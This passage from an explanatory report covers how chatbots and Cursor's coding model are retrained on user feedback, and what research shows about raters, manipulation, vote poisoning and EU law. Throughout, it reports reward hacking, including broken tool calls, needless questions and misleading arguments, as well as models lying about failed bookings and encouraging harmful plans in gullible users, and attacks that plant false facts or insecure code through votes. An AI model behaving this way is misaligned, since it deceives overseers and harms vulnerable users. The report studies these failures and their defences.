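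Delayed feedback can leave a helpful reply without credit. Suppose a user asks for a birthday dinner menu, and the model asks whether any guest has an allergy. The user answers without reacting to the question, then gives the finished menu a thumbs-up. The question made the menu safer, but the reward model is trained on a short reply with no thumbs-up and a long reply with one. It learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions, so the chat model may write a menu without asking about allergies.

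**Ending bias** arises because users often give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the model is thanking them or wishing them good night. The reward model then scores these pleasantries highly, although the satisfaction built up earlier. The same mistake led Meta's hearts model to favour "bye". Nie and colleagues also link this bias to ChatGPT's sycophancy, although OpenAI's account does not mention the ends of conversations.

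Some activities attract a higher share of positive reactions than others, whatever the quality of the replies. If 90 percent of reactions to romantic role-play were positive and only 50 percent of those to pictures were, a reward model could predict reactions well just by recognising the activity. If both activities got the same number of reactions, a model that always predicted "positive" for role-play and guessed at random for pictures would be right 70 percent of the time, but it could not rank two role-play replies by quality.

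**Confounding context.** A user who has been delighted for ten messages will probably like the next reply too, even if it is dull. The reward model's score then depends too much on the delight in the earlier messages and too little on the reply itself. An angry user can make a good reply look bad in the same way.

These biases arise even if every user reacts honestly. Malicious votes, which a later section covers, add errors of another kind.

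Nie and colleagues used the predictions only to help rank candidate answers. The model writes several replies to the same message, and reward models score them. The best reply becomes a training example for the next version if its score is high enough. User reactions contribute to the ranking, but the raters' preferences remain the main reward.

Ranking removes some of the distortion because all the candidate replies answer the same message in the same conversation, so a cheerful user or a popular activity raises all their scores. The preference for farewells and long answers remains, because candidates can differ in both. Ranking's main advantage is that it can choose only from replies the model already writes, which limits how much one round of training can change the model.

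That limit weakens if a company repeats the process. Suppose 1 percent of the model's replies contain a needless farewell, and the ranking always picks a reply with one if it can. With ten candidates per message, about 10 percent of the chosen replies would contain a farewell. If the next version started at that rate and went through the same process, 63 percent of the chosen replies would contain one. Meta's hearts model also chose among candidates, four at a time, and using it repeatedly over thousands of training steps still made "bye" more common.

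Nie and colleagues therefore watch for signs that a reward model has gained too much influence. In their twelfth version, a reward model trained on user conversations scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 percent in successful versions. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, one measure of engagement hardly moved and the other fell by 2.9 percent, which was more consistent with the second score. The researchers now aim for about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent, or a large gap between the two scores, as a warning.

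They also track habits such as emoji, lists and stock phrases, because removing a bias from the reward model may not be enough. In one experiment, they deleted all emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

Meta's checks cover response characteristics such as positive sentiment, preachiness and needless refusals, but not sycophancy, which was part of what went wrong at OpenAI. Measuring engagement does not make up for this omission, since people may return to a character that always takes their side. Some skills also declined before the public launch. The seventh version scored 50.5 percent on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model it came from. That loss may matter little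 in chats with fictional characters, but it would matter if Meta used the same model to help with homework.

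## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users every few hours

Meta and OpenAI trained on hearts and thumbs, but the code-editor company Cursor infers whether programmers are satisfied from what they do next, such as keeping its AI agent's code or complaining about it. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how the company uses this behaviour to retrain Composer, its own coding model. A new version can go live as often as every five hours. (SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor announced, and the editor now has the name Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

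### From a programmer's behaviour to new weights

Composer learns most of its programming before anyone uses it. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, research lead Federico Cassano says that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback.

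The live loop then has five steps.

1. Programmers work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond.
2. Software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs its test suites on the new version, looking for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

Cursor retrains its model on real users because a simulation can imitate a programmer's computer much better than it can imitate the programmer. Cassano adds that the model can sometimes detect a simulation, and then behaves differently.

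Cursor keeps its reward formula secret, but *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two measures that the company uses in live trials. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's files after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the code worked. A user who moves on to another feature suggests that it did, while one who pastes in an error report suggests that it didn't.

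Flattery is less likely to earn this kind of feedback than to earn a thumbs-up, but the feedback still depends on who gives it. In a study of tens of thousands of users, summarised by Cursor, more experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. Cursor also reports that the most engaged 10 percent of users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, or roughly 17 times as much per person as everyone else. Unless Cursor corrects for this, Composer learns mainly from these users. Users who dislike Composer may also switch to another company's model, and Composer then gets no more feedback from them. OpenAI's models, for example, remain available in the editor (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

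### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a smaller model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the example reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

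0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor's real formula is more complicated, but the new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came almost entirely from fewer unwanted ones.

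The training method estimates which change in the weights would raise the average reward:

change = average of (reward × direction that makes the action more likely)

A positive reward makes an action more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of 0 has no effect. Cursor has to average over actions by the version it is training. Suppose an old version rewrote whole files, users objected, and the current version has stopped doing this. More of the old complaints would not reveal the current version's faults, and training on them could make it edit less and less, until it avoided large edits that users wanted.

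Live data is noisier than simulated data. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so a kept edit may mean only that the task was easy. Cursor needs very large batches to average out this noise.

### Small gains for Composer 1.5

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test of live training on Composer 1.5.

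| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes and users previously kept 80 of every 100 edits, they would now keep about 82. The post doesn't include the number of users or margins of error. The first two measures are also weaker evidence because they are close to what the loop rewards, as was the case with Google's acceptance figures. The test did not measure bugs or security flaws.

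Other developers have tried similar loops. The team that makes the training software RLinf built an open-source imitation of Tab's training loop. The system, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, which would penalise a suggestion that someone was reading carefully. The team had too few real users, so a language model scored the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average test score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than that of a model about twenty times its size. But a language model also marked the test, so the result doesn't show that programmers would prefer the suggestions. Cognition, which makes a rival coding agent, says that feedback from real users directly drives its training runs.

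### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

The rewards below are invented, for a task on which Composer succeeds 20 percent of the time.

| Action and outcome | Reward before the repair | Reward after |
|---|---|---|
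| Valid call, task succeeds (20%) | +1 | +1 |
| Valid call, task fails (80%) | −1 | −1 |
| Broken call | None (example discarded) | −1 |

A valid attempt at a hard task receives an average reward of −0.6. An example with a broken call is discarded and has no effect on the weights, so it works like a reward of 0. Training therefore makes valid attempts at hard tasks less likely and broken calls relatively more likely, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

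Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With a reward of −1, a broken call is worse than trying. The penalty has to be large enough, because if trying earned −0.6 on average, a broken call at −0.5 would still score higher.

A penalty at the end of a long task is also a poor way to correct one bad tool call among hundreds. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method, used for a later version. Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's predictions. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to make similar predictions without the hint.

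### Questions that replaced edits

Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. The next table again uses invented rewards and assumes that users would keep the edit 40 percent of the time.

| Action and outcome | Reward before the repair | Reward after one possible repair |
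|---|---|---|
| Edit, user keeps it (40%) | +1 | +1 |
| Edit, user rejects it (60%) | −1 | −1 |
| Question, no edit | 0 | −0.3 |

The edit earns an average of −0.2, so asking a question is better. Cursor says this incentive never reversed and that the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if it had not intervened. It noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, but has not published the new rule.

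With the 0.3 penalty for questions in the last column, editing is the better choice whenever its chance of success is above 35 percent. But a fixed penalty also applies to useful questions. A fairer rule would give a question credit for the edit that follows it. If the user's answer raises the chance of success from 40 to 90 percent, the average reward for the edit rises from −0.2 to 0.8. A pointless question would earn no credit. Meta's character models had the opposite problem, since their feedback favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Both companies scored questions without counting their later benefit.

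Both of Composer's hacks depended on an action that never lost any reward. Tab also has such an action, showing nothing, but that is often the right choice when the programmer hasn't asked for anything, whereas Composer's users have asked for work.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, they write, cheating produces a higher score, whereas real users object when their work goes wrong, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

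This is a good argument when users notice a fault soon. If Composer's edit breaks a build, the programmer may paste the error into the chat within minutes, and the complaint can help train the next version. But the two hacks are weak evidence for the argument. Users presumably saw the broken tool calls fail, yet Cursor's software discarded those examples. Cursor found the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring and does not mention user complaints.

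Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Composer 2.5 had to rebuild features that Cursor had deleted from existing programs. In one case, the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface. Cursor's monitoring agents helped find both cases without user complaints.

A hidden security flaw is a much harder test of Cursor's argument. Suppose a programmer asks for a page that displays a customer's invoice. Composer writes code that finds the invoice by the number in the web address but doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer. The programmer opens a test invoice, sees the right amounts and moves on. Anyone who changes the number in the address can read other customers' invoices. The edit stays in the code and the programmer is satisfied, so both signals are positive.

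Training could even make such flaws more common. Suppose users keep 90 of every 100 edits that omit the check, but only 88 of every 100 that include it, because the check sometimes blocks their test accounts. If a kept edit gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets −1, edits without the check average 0.80 and edits with it average 0.76, so training would favour omitting it. If users kept both kinds equally often, the reward would favour neither, and whether Composer included the check would depend on its earlier training.

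Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If someone discovers the invoice flaw after 90 days, Cursor could have released 432 newer versions by then. Cursor could wait 30 days before rewarding an edit, but the training loop depends on fresh data, and this data would come from a model up to 144 versions out of date.

Cursor could instead use security flaws that are discovered late to write tests. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes Cursor Blame, a tool that traces finished code back to the request that produced it. Cursor uses it to find tasks for its test suite. Cursor could trace security repairs in the same way, then check every new version of the model for the same kind of flaw.

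### What reviewers can check when versions change daily

At full speed, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week, so an outside test that took a week would describe an old version. Outsiders can still test the main releases. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 67 and GPT-5.5 at 65, both at high settings. That score is useful evidence about one release, but not about every later update. Epoch AI, which tracks model performance, takes its scores for Cursor's main test suite from Cursor's own leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

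That suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and the company updates it every few months. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also lists tests of ambiguous requests, instruction-following, code quality and interruptions, but no separate security test. Another test checks that the model doesn't edit code when the user only asked a question. A model that never edited code could do well on that test, but it would fail many CursorBench tasks.

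The technical report says that using real sessions completely avoids contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. Cursor's later *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses contamination from an old copy of the company's codebase, which was accidentally included in that model's training data and gave it an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left out the score and removed the codebase from the training data for future models.

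Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose each version scores 0.1 points lower than the last, and Cursor stops a release only if the score falls by a full point from one version to the next. After 30 versions, or about six days, the model would be 3 points worse and Cursor would not have stopped any release. Comparing each version with a fixed one from the previous month would reveal the decline. Cursor's alerts for unusual numbers of tool errors might have caught the broken calls, but they too work only if the rate treated as normal doesn't rise along with the fault.

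Live trials also have a timing problem. If a version is online for five hours, its users may be mostly European programmers in the morning or mostly Americans in the afternoon. Google's measure of code survival takes 14 days, long enough for Cursor to release 67 versions. To use such a measure, Cursor would have to record which version produced each edit and keep some users on a fixed version for comparison.

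Reviewers can more easily check the parts of the loop that don't change every five hours: the reward rules, the reasons for discarding data, the tests and the limits that stop a release. Asking which actions can never receive a negative reward could have uncovered both hacks before training began. Cursor should also keep old weights, so that it can reproduce a fault and return to an earlier version. Its evaluations already run on a fixed copy of the editor and its servers, which keeps changes in the product from being mistaken for changes in the model. A bank might reasonably want to use a fixed version too, and accept updates only after its own tests. (A later section covers the legal treatment of continuing changes.)

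### A separate loop for each organisation

Cursor says it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A company with unusual libraries could benefit, as Google did when it trained on its own code, but it would produce far less feedback than all of Cursor's users together. A company with a thousandth of the traffic would need about 1,000 times as long to collect the same amount of data. If its model were updated just as often as Composer, random error in the average reward would be about 32 times as large, because this error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

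The feedback would also come from people with similar habits. Some of Cursor's wider user base would notice the missing check on the invoice page and reject the code, but at a company where nobody makes that check, all the feedback might reward code without it. The company's security specialists should therefore write some of the tests, since CursorBench reflects how Cursor's engineers work, and the programmers giving feedback may all miss the same problem.

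Separate models would also multiply the work of reviewing them. A hundred organisations with five-hour loops could produce 480 versions a day. Each model might memorise private code or passwords, so Cursor would have to keep its weights and training data apart from those of other customers. In October 2026, thieves took several customers' unfinished weights from Fireworks AI, which helped Cursor run its live training. An organisation considering its own loop should ask which suppliers will hold its model, and whether anything learned from its code will reach the version everyone else uses.

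## Experiments with mistaken, vulnerable and malicious feedback

Cursor's developers expect users to object when the model's work goes wrong. But users can't object to a fault they don't notice, and some like answers that harm them. Others may vote dishonestly to change what the model tells everyone else. Researchers have studied each of these problems in experiments where they could compare the feedback with the truth.

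### Raters with three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes it more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. In the other, a small DeepSeek model wrote programs. The researchers trained both models with rewards that imitated human judgement. People then judged each model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

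The 35 people who judged the story answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the story but had only three minutes per question, and a typical story of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) would take about 15 minutes to read. Ten engineering and computing students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct judgements.

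The researchers tried two reward models for the stories, one trained on earlier judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, because the students typically wrote only two or three themselves. The table shows the change in approval in percentage points and the other results as percentages before and after training.

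| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier judgements | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. Raters had an error rate of 58.5 percent on the story answers, worse than the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Both groups put in at least as much effort as before. The story raters used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

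After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. In one case, the rater's tests made the worse program look better. The trained model's program passed all of them but only 26.8 percent of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

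### Flaws in the training set-up

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the typical length. For 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The story model therefore had little chance of earning its reward through accuracy, so it learned to bluff.

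Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full stories. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories again, the new model learned little but still didn't hack the reward, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

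They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but nobody has tested how much this mattered. Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic, because hurried raters can't check long documents either. This is a reasonable defence of giving the reward model incomplete information, but a company would not deliberately hide a document from the model that has to answer questions about it. It could do so by accident, so it should check that its training examples contain enough information to answer the questions.

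The raters' mistakes are still good evidence that hurried people accept well-argued wrong answers, but weak evidence about how often competent training would produce a model that exploits this.

A later experiment suggests that a model can learn to get wrong answers accepted even when the judge can read the whole answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged its work, and saw each problem and the whole visible solution. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge was an AI, so the result doesn't show how often people would accept such solutions.

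The same problem arises with references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that someone has to check an answer's references to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced. Checking is expensive, and companies that collect preferences for training usually skip it.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Unlike a paid rater, a user may have a personal stake in an answer and want the model to approve of a bad decision. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

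In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, people talked to the model as they might to a therapist. Some wanted support for a harmful habit and gave a thumbs-up when they got it, so the model learned to encourage them.

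The researchers first assumed that every user would reward such answers. In the therapy conversations, they then made only some users susceptible, using background notes that portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This still happened when the notes did not explicitly say that the user was gullible.

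An average satisfaction score can count this as an improvement. Suppose that 200 of a company's 10,000 users are susceptible. Sound advice satisfies 80 percent of the other users but only 30 percent of the susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement satisfies 90 percent of the susceptible ones. If the model learns to target them, average satisfaction changes from

0.98 · 80 + 0.02 · 30 = 79.0 percent

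to

0.98 · 80 + 0.02 · 90 = 80.2 percent

The company would see a gain of 1.2 points, and an A/B test would favour the harmful version. Reporting satisfaction separately for susceptible users would not reveal the harm either, because their score would have tripled. The company has to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether the advice was sound.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxic language also did not detect the problem. Models trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no differently from the original model, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A company could check for such targeting by asking for the same advice twice, changing only the description of the user, and comparing the answers.

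Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, but it improved the public test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations often worked better. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking people out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

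The experiment had no real users, and the researchers admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion weights, also learned harmful behaviour, but all of them are old by the standards of 2026. The argument depends mostly on whether at least a few real people reward answers that harm them.

### What real users reward

Evidence from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, suggests that some do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations.

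The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. The share of thumbs-up was above average in interactions with a moderate or severe risk of these harms, and in those where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was much lower where users regretted acting on Claude's suggestions, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Votes can therefore reveal a harm that the user recognises before voting, but a person who still believes a false story has no reason to give a thumbs-down.

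This supports the assumption about users in the simulation, but it doesn't show that Claude learned to target anyone. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated more careful replies. However, Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows that such problems can reach a released product.

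Companies can also test for manipulation with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether participants changed their beliefs or decisions. Both measures are useful because manipulative tactics can fail.

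### False facts planted with votes

The susceptible users in these studies vote honestly. "LLM Hypnosis", an MIT study published in 2025 and later revised, instead examines whether one dishonest user with an ordinary account could change what a model tells everyone else. Such a user can write prompts and vote on the replies, but can't edit the training data. The attacker gets the model to produce a false or unsafe answer some of the time and uses votes to favour it.

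The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback in a simulated training set and trained open models with about 7 billion weights. They did not attack a live service. In the main test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10 percent) were poisoned, meaning they came from the attacker.

For comparison, they tested an attacker who could write directly into the training data. The table shows how often the trained models chose or produced the planted content, with figures from before the attack in brackets.

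| Attacker's access and planted content | Multiple choice | Open questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access, false facts | 97% | 93% |
| Votes only, invented animal | 51–65% (5%) | No lasting effect in the main test |
| Votes only, false financial news | 81% (34%) | No lasting effect in the main test |
| Votes only, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Direct access was much more powerful than voting, so the figures of 97 and 93 percent don't show what an ordinary user can do. When users could only vote, the model often picked the invented animal from two options but did not describe it as real when asked what it was. In a larger run, 16 percent of open answers repeated the planted content, but half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and few companies would have such a high share of malicious votes.

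The coding result is more worrying because it appeared in open tasks at the 10 percent level. The model learned to omit a standard security check when connecting to a website. It could already write both the safe and the unsafe version, so the votes only had to change which one it was more likely to write. Someone who asked for such a program might not notice the omission, because the program would still work.

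A general knowledge test did not reveal the attack. The models scored about the same as before, because the questions were unrelated to the planted facts or the missing security check.

Adding honest votes did not dilute the attack much. In the financial news test, 100 poisoned examples had a clear effect, and the model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time when the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. But Meta trained its hearts reward model on a million replies, 100 times the number of ordinary examples in this test, and the study doesn't show whether 100 dishonest votes would matter at that scale.

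The result also depended on the training method. With another common method, the effect was only 11 percent on multiple choice and 5 percent on open questions. The researchers call this comparable to their main result, which overstates the weaker effect. They also couldn't test the private safeguards of commercial services. The study is convincing evidence that votes can plant content in small models, but it doesn't reliably show how easily someone could do this to ChatGPT or Claude.

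### Which errors each defence can catch

A company that trains on feedback has several defences, but most of them address only some of these problems.

| Defence | Raters' mistakes | Harm to susceptible users | Malicious votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits per account | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker has many accounts |
| Review of votes that change facts | Factual mistakes | False beliefs, but not bad advice | False facts; insecure code if reviewers look for it |
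| Expert checks on a sample | Yes | Only if the sample includes such users | Large attacks |
| Help for raters | Yes | No | No |
| Holding back updates | Yes, if accuracy fails to rise with approval | Only if the tests describe such users | Yes, if the tests cover the planted content |

Limits on how many votes count from each account cost little and make a one-person attack harder. If a company counts at most five votes per account in a training run, an attacker needs 20 accounts to contribute 100 votes. The company can also train on a random sample of accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies crowdsourced fact-checking, estimates that counting only 1 percent of participants would force a manipulator to control a hundred times as many accounts. Sampling so few accounts also discards most honest votes, so it suits companies with far more feedback than they need.

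Fact-checking services can also look for groups of accounts that keep voting on the same items. Chatbot users mostly rate their own conversations, so a company would instead have to look for accounts that keep rewarding the same unusual claim. Neither method helps with susceptible users, who may each vote only once.

Before training on users' votes, a company could check whether the votes reward false claims. Software could put the user's question to the current model in a new conversation and compare its answer with the one the user liked. If the two disagree about a fact, a reviewer would check a reliable source. Some disagreements will be legitimate, for example because a central bank has just changed its interest rate. Reviewers need enough time to check, or they will repeat the mistakes of Wen's raters.

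Expert checks work well for common errors. If raters misjudge 48 percent of answers, an expert who rechecks 100 answers will find about 48 mistakes. Rare attacks are easier to miss. If 100 of 10,100 votes are poisoned, a random 1 percent sample has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The company should therefore check extra examples from areas where a mistake could do serious harm, such as health, money, security and personal crises.

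Experts' judgements can also improve the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded answers for being correct rather than for seeming correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Helping raters can make ordinary checking more accurate, but the type of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

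The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters trust it too much when it was wrong. Similarly, in Wen's experiment, a persuasive argument led raters away from the correct answer.

With search results and quotations, the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of this gain, because some raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues later tested more experienced raters, and combined accuracy reached 90.3 percent when these raters had no help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A company should therefore retest its rating tools as its raters improve.

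An AI critic can also argue against an answer before a judge scores it. In the mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent and largely prevented the later decline. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not it was right. A 150-word limit fixed this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a fault.

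Holding back updates is the last chance to stop an error that got past the other defences. The company asks the old and new models questions with known answers and delays the release if the new model's answers are worse. In Wen's experiment, such a test would have shown that approval had risen while accuracy had not. To protect susceptible users, the test should include requests from people who seem dependent or in distress, and compare the advice they get with the advice given to others.

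A fixed list of general questions would probably miss a planted fact, because an attacker can choose any subject. The company should therefore add questions about claims that recent votes have favoured. It should ask them as both multiple-choice and open questions, because the invented animal appeared mainly in answers to multiple-choice questions. For code, it should ask for complete programs and check them for missing security steps. If a company releases a new model every few hours, as Cursor can, software has to block a suspicious update until a person can examine it.

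## European law on adapted models that keep learning

Most of the companies in the earlier cases decided for themselves how to test an adapted model and when to release it. In the European Union, the AI Act, in force since August 2024, now dictates some of those decisions. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what a system is for. It imposes many more duties for a model that decides who gets work than for one that drafts advertisements, even if both were adapted from the same downloaded model.

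The Act takes effect in stages, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for a list of sensitive uses, including managing workers. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

In a hypothetical example of how the rules work, a haulage firm with 600 drivers downloads an open model with 8 billion weights. The firm fine-tunes the model on dispatch logs and customers' ratings of drivers, then uses it to rank the drivers for each shift. Every month, the firm trains the model again on the latest ratings.

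### Whether the shift planner is high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating their performance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a system very close to the haulage firm's planner, a logistics company's scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, declined shifts and ratings, and gives the most important shifts to those at the top. The Commission classes it as high-risk because workers lower down may get fewer shifts, less pay and less predictable hours.

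The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be legally binding. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing for employers, still treats them as the best indication so far of how regulators will classify systems.

Asking a dispatcher to approve each roster would not change the classification, because the system would have the same purpose. Scoring the drivers in one program and allocating the shifts in another would not change it either, because the Commission would assess the two together. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking drivers by their ratings is profiling. The rules also protect self-employed drivers.

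The firm could avoid the high-risk duties by leaving the ratings out. A planner that uses only drivers' stated availability, licences and distance from the depot falls outside this part of the list, provided none of these is a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

An assistant that explains why shipment 4417 is late would probably fall outside too. The Commission gives the example of a courier company whose software tracks parcels, notices unexpected routes and alerts only the employee in charge. If the haulage firm added route deviations to drivers' performance records, the same software would become a tool for monitoring workers.

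### Provider or deployer

The Act puts most duties on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has someone develop it) and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The haulage firm is therefore a provider, even though it does not sell the planner, and also a deployer, because its dispatchers use the planner.

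| What the firm does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Uses a supplier's high-risk shift planner as delivered | Deployer |
| Retrains that planner so heavily that the law counts it as a substantial modification | Provider and deployer |
| Turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking drivers | Provider and deployer |
| Builds its own planner around an open model | Provider and deployer |

A company that alters someone else's system in one of these ways replaces the original supplier as provider. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the supplier must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so suppliers of general-purpose assistants have an obvious reason to include that restriction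 in their terms.

The haulage firm started from a model, which the Act treats separately from a complete AI system. The firm and the model's maker have to agree in writing on the information and help that the firm needs. People who publish free, open-source tools are exempt from this duty, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaching the duty. In practice, the firm accepts a standard licence and downloads a file, and the maker may never learn that the firm exists. A maker probably could not sign a useful agreement with everyone who does this, so the firm should expect to discover the model's weaknesses through its own tests.

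### Data, logs and human oversight

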